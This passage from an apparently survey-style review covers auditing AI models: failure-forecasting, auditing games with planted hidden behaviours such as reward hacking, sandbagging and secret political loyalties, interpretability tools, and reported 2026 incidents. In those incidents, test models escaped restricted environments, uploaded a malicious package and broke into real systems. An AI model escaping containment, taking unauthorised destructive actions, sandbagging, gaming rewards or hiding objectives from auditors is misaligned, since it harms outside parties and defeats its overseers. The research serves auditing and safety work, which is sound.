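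Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe on the last token of the problem reached 58.4% (± 7.5 points), barely better than chance. A classifier that used confidence signals from the model's written reasoning reached 69.2% (± 10.1 points), but the two ranges overlap, so its lead is uncertain. Confidence signals usually come from the probabilities of output tokens, so this classifier probably relies on the model's outputs rather than its internals.

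Even 58.4% may be too high, because it comes from the best-performing layer. With few labelled cases and dozens of layers, one layer is likely to do well by luck. Ishraq and colleagues found that the probes' accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers. When they chose the layer using data separate from the test data, accuracy was 55.2%.

### Reading a problem's difficulty

Ishraq and colleagues trained the probes for their own entry without robustness labels. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solve 497 olympiad problems and used the length of its reasoning as a measure of difficulty. For each model in the small-model track, they trained linear probes to predict this length from the model's activations on the problem text. The entry averages the predictions of the probes from all layers and classifies the solution as robust if the average is below a threshold.

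| Method | Small-model validation cases | Main-track validation cases | Published small-model cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every problem, set per model | 9 of 14 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 34 |
| Length of the problem text | Not given | 12 of 21 | 24 of 34 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 of 14 | 14 of 21 | 28 of 34 |

A lead of one or two validation cases means little. The published cases show a larger gain, but the team had already used them to decide that easier problems should count as robust. It also set the thresholds using information about the validation labels inferred from the scores of earlier submissions. A predictor based only on the problem's wording ranked the published cases almost as well as the probe (AUC-ROC 0.871 versus 0.883).

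In all 20 cases where two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed. Robustness in this contest therefore seems to depend mostly on the problem, which helps explain why the problem text is so informative and leaves little for a particular model's internals to add. In a small sample, the alteration that most often decided the label was an added statement that contradicted the rest of the problem, where the correct response is that no solution exists. Ishraq and colleagues tested one of the models, Skywork, on similar contradictions, and it pointed out none of them in 274 attempts.

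The relation between difficulty and robustness also reversed on 137 cases from an easier collection of problems, where the probe's AUC-ROC fell to 0.346. Most labels there depended on moving the problem to a different setting, and the easy problems had been altered this way more often. Other scores failed in the same way. One based on how familiar the text was to the model reached 0.867 on the published cases but was correct on only 4 of the 14 validation cases. The team rejected twenty hypotheses in all, though most tests had too few labelled cases to detect a moderate effect.

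The contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists the closing workshop for 11 December 2026. As of early December, no final results or winning methods appear to be public.

### Forecasting rare failures from outputs

A developer may care less about any single answer than about whether the model will fail at all once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the model's outputs alone. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe when a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability still reflects the risk.

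The team found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1 / p(n)) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. The method estimates them from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose that p is one in 100 million for the top query in 100, and one in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If this continues, p will be one in 100 for the top query in 10,000 and about one in three for the top one in a million. 

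Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

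Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which requires access to output probabilities. In a smaller test that needed only the model's responses, the team sampled at least 100 responses to each query. The method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method also worked on 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The team forecast how likely the model was to choose an option such as seeking power in a multiple-choice question under the worst prompt. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

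Jones and colleagues make forecasts for a whole population of queries, whereas Huang and colleagues score individual answers, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries resemble the test queries. They did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

### Using the scores against an attacker

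A defender with a good score for each answer could send doubtful answers to a person or a second model, or choose which test cases to check by hand. But when errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors caught. In the price task with another currency, the model was right 91% of the time. With an AUC-ROC of 0.856, a defender might plausibly catch three quarters of the errors by flagging a quarter of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, that would mean about 68 errors caught and 228 false alarms.

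Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can help a developer decide whether to fix a model before release, or track how close a deployed model is to its first serious failure. They can also guide the search for failures, and the team used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

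All of these methods need someone to supply the inputs. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy, and the AIMO organisers chose their types of alteration in advance. Ranking such inputs only requires the failures to score worse than the successes on average. An attacker can search far more inputs, needs only one that works, and can look for failures with safe scores.

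Producing failures is difficult even without an attacker. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to generate realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training the model on those samples. This baseline needs ordinary sampling to find some failures before it can produce more.

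A score could still guide a search by rewarding inputs on which the model seems likely to fail, but the result would depend on how accurate the score is for inputs unlike those it was built on. A search for low-confidence inputs would have avoided the rings that beat KataGo, because KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100%.

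## Audits with planted flaws and audits of released models

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what an audit should find. They can show one auditor only the model's answers, show another the same answers plus a readout of its internals, and measure how much the readout helps. The drawback is that a planted flaw may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident.

### Hidden rules with true, false or missing explanations

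An auditor can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. If the auditor uses an interpretability tool as well, the audit's findings may come from the model's explanations rather than from the tool. To separate the two sources, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how truthfully the models in *Pando* explain their answers.

They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every input lists ten facts, or fields, about a car, a film or a situation in which the model could break a safety policy. The rule is a decision tree that depends on one to four of these fields. For example, a model might break the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to add the true reason to their answers, a third to cite a false reason involving entirely different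 fields, and a third to give no reason.

For each model, all auditors received the same ten random inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 wrote a likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The auditors differed only in what else GPT-5.1 received: nothing, the model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because", or the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's answers. The last row shows the results of a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their votes.

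| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
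| None, but the program assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The margins of error are about two points either way. Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any tool when they answered truthfully, but when they gave false explanations, the auditor did slightly worse than with no extra information. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing never added more than half a point.

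The advantage of relevance patching grew to about ten points when auditors had only three examples. It was also better at identifying the rule's fields than its accuracy suggests. Without explanations, its F1 score for naming them was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for examples alone. But an auditor also needs the thresholds, such as a risk above 70, and ten examples are rarely enough to determine them. For rules with four fields, every auditor's accuracy was between 57% and 61%.

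The decision-tree program used no internals, yet it scored only 0.2 to 3.1 points below relevance patching and did about as well as plain gradients. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped nearly as much as access to the network, but auditors of real models rarely have that knowledge.

### Why gradients helped

The gradient tool gives each field the score

importance = sum over the field's tokens of |gradient of (score for "yes" − score for "no")|

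where the gradient is taken with respect to the token's input vector. The score estimates how far a small change to the field would move the decision. If the rule ignores a car's colour, changing the colour should hardly matter, however clearly the network represents it.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by measuring what made each tool's scores vary across five fields in the car task. For the logit lens, which field it was explained 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the input mentioned a colour or a brand, which the auditor could already see by reading it. Scores from the sparse autoencoder's features separated the fields in the rule from the rest no better than chance.

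The team then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving the auditor. The agent tried 78 variants, gained one or two points over relevance patching, and found no new source of information. Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any internal readout can add to the answers and explanations an auditor already has.

The auditors could not choose their ten inputs, which probably favours gradients. A tester who could change one field at a time would see which fields affect the answer, which is much the same information a gradient provides. The models are also small, and their rules are much neater than most real flaws.

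### Teams and agents searching for hidden behaviour

In Pando, the auditor knows that the answer lies in ten labelled fields. An auditing game is more open, because one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and other teams investigate it without knowing what the behaviour is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or scoring well in training without doing what the developers want. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

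In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) add that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. This is encouraging for white-box methods, but the teams had different kinds of access, so we can't tell from the number of successful teams how much the internals contributed.

Auditors did worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team had to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The team could not identify them with black-box access alone. Sparse autoencoders and probes later looked promising, but the researchers tried these only once they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that the results are not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

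Human games are also hard to repeat because auditors cannot play again once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out. AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from fictional documents describing it. The team then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

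The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
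| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| No tool | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. It turned three methods that added nothing into the three best tools in the study.

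White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but continuing raw text with a helper reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations, the white-box average was within a point of chat alone. After the stronger training, white-box tools made the agent 3.5 to 3.8 points worse. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and steering towards confession. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did little for any type of model.

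One exception was a model that argues against proposed AI regulations. For one of the model's four versions, the agent identified this behavior in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With an activation oracle, the agent succeeded in 14 attempts. With either of two helper methods that use no internals, it succeeded in 15.

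The agent often failed to use the right evidence when a tool provided it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

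The comparison does not fully equalise effort. The agent had a limit of 25,000 tokens, but tool output did not count towards it, so the helper methods could run many extra prompts without using up the limit. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find from internals than natural ones. The poor white-box results are therefore stronger evidence against those methods.

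Comparing a model with a reference version may be a better use of access. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one such method beat earlier tools by a wide margin on AuditBench models trained on documents, but performed close to the baseline on those trained on conversations.

### When the result depends on knowing what to ask

Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower behaviour. Their models, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of such conversations and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

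The researchers tried five black-box methods, including direct questions and fixing the first words of the reply. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the method and model |

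Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones unless it was told the politician. Given both the politician and the trigger, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the loyal models. But the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so even a positive result was hard to interpret.

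These audits were fairly small, with ten hand-written prompts per method and three responses to each. A program that tried extreme views on behalf of many politicians might well find the loyalty, since it appears so often in the right conversation. The audits also used no white-box tools, so they do not show whether examining internals would reveal what black-box testing missed. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle crucial failures that behavioural methods miss. A language model that read the training data did pick out poisoned examples, even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell.

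Black-box testing did far better in a November 2026 study where the auditor was told what kinds of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from a large stroke trial to train models that predict death or dependency from 25 facts about a patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left another eight clean. Some of the flawed models underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, with access only to the model's predictions.

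Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but about 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models.

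Giving Astra the weights made little difference to how well it described the two clean neural networks. Its descriptions reproduced their predictions with an r² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights helped on networks with planted flaws. A short program written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24, which shows how much easier a search is when the auditor knows what to look for. The search also covered only 25 inputs, which is far easier than searching every possible conversation.

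### Steering as a test for bias

Some properties are hard to vary in text. An auditor can change "he" to "she" in a loan application, but a model may also respond to many subtler signs of gender. In January 2026, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, proposed varying the concept inside the model instead. They find a direction v that represents gender or race, remove explicit mentions of it from the text, and compute

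new activations = activations with the concept set to neutral + λ × v

for values of λ from −1 to 1. They then fit a straight line to the model's decisions as λ changes. A steep slope means that the decision depends on the concept.

In a credit-scoring task, an ordinary black-box test of Llama 3.1 8B found a gap of less than one percentage point between men and women, while steering the model produced a gap of 5 points. In another task, Saul-7B, a legal model, had to convict or acquit a speaker based on a short text. Changing the speaker's dialect from White Mainstream English to African American Language raised convictions by 2.9 points, while steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers raised them by 19.7 points.

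Black-box tests did find bias in Saul-7B when the researchers stated the speaker's race outright, but convictions of Black speakers were 14.7 points *lower* than those of white speakers. The black-box tests therefore gave conflicting answers depending on how they signalled race. Steering was more consistent for the other three models, where two race directions taken from different data gave similar results. For Saul-7B, the second direction gave 4.6 points instead of 19.7. The two directions came from different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

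A slope along an internal direction also does not prove that any real applicant would receive a different decision. Cyberey and colleagues address this by adding stronger implicit signs of gender to the text, and the black-box results then moved towards the steering estimates. This is closer to an advance prediction than anything in AuditBench, because an internal measurement indicated a bias that the first behavioural test had missed, and a better test then supported it. However, the auditors themselves chose to test for gender and race bias, and steering would not have revealed a weakness that nobody had thought of.

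### Activation readers with blind spots of their own

Activation oracles seem to avoid that limitation because an auditor can ask them open questions, but an oracle is itself a trained model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on a particular model's activations makes it better at reading that model.

They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then asked oracles to name the secret word from the models' activations.

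| Whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle that should have been best suited to the task performed worst, although it could still report other words. When the researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle from the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but often found "moon", and the oracle from the "moon" model did the reverse.

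The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late layers identified the secret word well above chance, but the oracle's final step ranked the word poorly. Removing the changes training made to layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation responsible. The oracle plausibly learns to disregard the word because it appears in every training example and so doesn't help distinguish one from another.

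The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, partly because all the oracles read these models less well. The study also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. Even so, it suggests that developers who train a reader on the model they want to audit risk teaching the reader to ignore a feature that is always present. A sensible test before relying on a reader would be to plant a known secret and check that the reader reports it.

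### What developers saw inside their models before release

No one has a full list of a released model's flaws, so it is harder to tell how much an audit missed than when the flaws were planted. The clearest public record of audits of released models comes from Anthropic, which includes interpretability results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model's alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Early versions took reckless actions during testing. One escaped from a restricted environment and then described how it had done so on public websites. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, interpretability tools showed that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation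 were active during misbehaviour.

Anthropic reported something similar in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking rules at the time. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

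These findings help in choosing a remedy, because a model that represents its action as a violation needs a different fix from one that has misunderstood its instructions. But they only explain reckless behaviour that testers had already seen. The internal evidence did not identify new situations in which it would occur.

### The incidents of 2026

Some of these models had meanwhile attacked real computer systems. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

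In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated companies, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems.

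Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI revealed that several of its own models had accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The review, an automated search of transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and then saw it take unauthorised actions.

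In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The audits had found milder recklessness but missed the situation that brought it out so strongly. This was a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its limits. Anthropic had never tried such an exercise, and neither the behavioural tests nor the internal analysis had pointed to one.

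Anthropic then examined the models' internals to test whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. One tool turns activations into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps where the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, these descriptions suggested it was real. A second tool found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts, partly because the first tool can make things up.

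Behavioural experiments gave clearer answers. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times. Anthropic also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Anthropic could therefore establish, without any interpretability tool, that the model's stated belief had little influence on what it did.

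The weakness might be exploitable, since an attacker could tell a model that a real target is part of an exercise. The models in the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has since added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution.

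## What access to internals can add in principle

Anthropic's new exercise fills one gap in its tests, but no set of tests can cover every situation. A short calculation shows how much we can conclude when a model passes every test in a set.

### What a clean set of tests proves

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n,

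p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, that limit is one in 1,000, so the model could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

The limit also holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. If a new source produces each input at most c times as often as the test source did, its failure rate is at most c × 3/n. With 3,000 tests and no failures, this limit is 1% for c = 10, but for c = 1,000 it is 100% and no longer constrains the failure rate.

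An opponent can make a failure far more common than it is in ordinary play. According to KataGo's developer, fewer than one game in 1,000 naturally produces a troublesome ring, so a tester who watched 1,000 games of self-play would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none. The tester could correctly conclude that KataGo loses less than 0.3% of such games because of rings. But the cyclic adversary won 97% of its games by forcing rings. Even if a ring did appear in self-play, the tester might not notice it, because both sides misjudge it and one of them still wins.

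### An upper limit on what a readout can add

Internals could help if they reveal how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. In their work on Pando, the audit with hidden yes-or-no rules, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on this help. Let D be the queries and answers an auditor already has, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Then

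gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I)

where the gain compares the best possible predictor with W to the best possible predictor without it. I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X:

I = average of log( P(Y | W, D, V, X) / P(Y | D, V, X) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats.

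If a tool's output carries 0.005 nats of information about the answer, it can raise an auditor's accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. An auditor who starts with no idea of the answer can reach this limit. If the tool always moves the auditor from 50% to a well-calibrated 55% confidence in one of the two answers, it carries almost exactly 0.005 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. Information can also leave accuracy unchanged. An auditor who is 90% sure of "yes" and becomes 80% or 99% sure will still answer "yes".

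The limit applies to ideal predictors, so it does not directly explain the 3 to 5 points that gradients added in Pando's experiments. A better auditor might have gotten part of that gain from the ten answers alone. The limit does imply that internals can't help at all when the queries or an honest explanation already determine the answer, because I is then zero.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare weakness. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, learning which inputs fail improves the accuracy of an auditor's predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points, although the same knowledge would be decisive for an attacker. Two research programmes deal more directly with untested inputs. One estimates the probability of a rare output, and the other proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

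### Estimating the chance of an output nobody has seen

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to measure the rates of events far too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They fed random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code, to three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token first.

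To get reference rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually produce no cases, so it could not distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered source q on which the event is more common than under the original source p. It corrects for this by computing

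estimate = average of p(x) / q(x) over all runs, counting zero where the event does not occur

If the altered source produces an input 10,000 times as often as the original, each event on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that favour the target and drew those tokens more often. The method only works if the search finds inputs that cause the event, which an attacker must also do.

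The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need a single such input. Suppose that a failure requires two independent internal conditions, each of which holds in one run in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, a researcher will see each condition about six or seven times but almost certainly never both together. The researcher can still multiply the two rates to get a joint rate of one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each final activation vector into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many would produce the target output. The result depends on the two parts being independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

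Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because estimating a rate can be much easier than finding an example. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives its probability. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output, even if they had never found an input that causes it.

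Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. Extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. The original scoring had partly hidden these errors because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a real tester would not have.

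Their own method also works on activations, but divides the rare event into easier steps:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ last level)

Here s is the target's score minus the best score of any other token, and the levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise towards zero. At each level, the method discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. If one activation in ten passes each level, nine levels are enough to reach activations as rare as one in a billion.

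This method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older extrapolation method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. This matters for safety because underestimates are the dangerous mistake there. Their method made some very low estimates because it relies on a simplified model of which activations normally occur, which fits rare activations badly.

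The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to remove sampling entirely. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated how each layer changes the whole distribution of activations. (The first author is yet another Wu.) As a simple case, take a neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average output is

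σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Knowing this doesn't require running any examples. The full method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, and passes these quantities from layer to layer.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Using as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated the rates of events as rare as one in 570,000 to within about 30%. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Trained networks remain an open problem, and the team expects a solution to need a record of how training changed the weights.

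The team conjectures that, given such a record, reasoning about a network's mechanism can match any estimation method. They call this bold, since it would imply that someone could estimate one chess network's win rate against another without having them play. If it were true, a developer could in principle use the weights of a program and a known adversary to estimate how often the program loses to it.

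Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would not predict a particular weakness in advance, because it doesn't identify the inputs that fail. The methods also need a precise definition of failure. It is easy to check whether a model outputs a given token, but KataGo's confidence doesn't reveal its mistake, since it can be 99% for a doomed ring as well as for a won game. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge the output, for example by deciding whether a piece of code has bugs. In Go, however, a judge with the same blind spot would miss the mistake.

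### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy instead of estimating its accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the model's true accuracy can't be lower. The most obvious proof runs the model on every possible input, but a researcher who understands the model's mechanism should be able to write a much shorter one.

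The study used 151 transformers trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Because a single attention layer mixes its inputs in a simple way, a proof can use correct answers on certain sequences with at most three different numbers to guarantee correct answers on sequences that combine them. Shorter proofs also use the head's stronger attention to larger numbers, and replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Wherever the explanation of the network leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst possible value for it.

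| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The preference for larger numbers as well | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simple approximations of two parts as well | 2²¹, about 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The later proofs lower it much more. The models themselves are just as accurate as before, so the loss comes from the explanations used in the proofs. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave better guarantees. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests competing explanations of one kind of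 network by turning them into proofs, and argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP, a part of such networks that earlier accounts had left unexplained.

The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors add up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the limit on the error after layer l as

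error(l) ≤ K × error(l − 1) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of one layer. The actual errors may largely cancel out, but the proof can't use this unless someone can show why.

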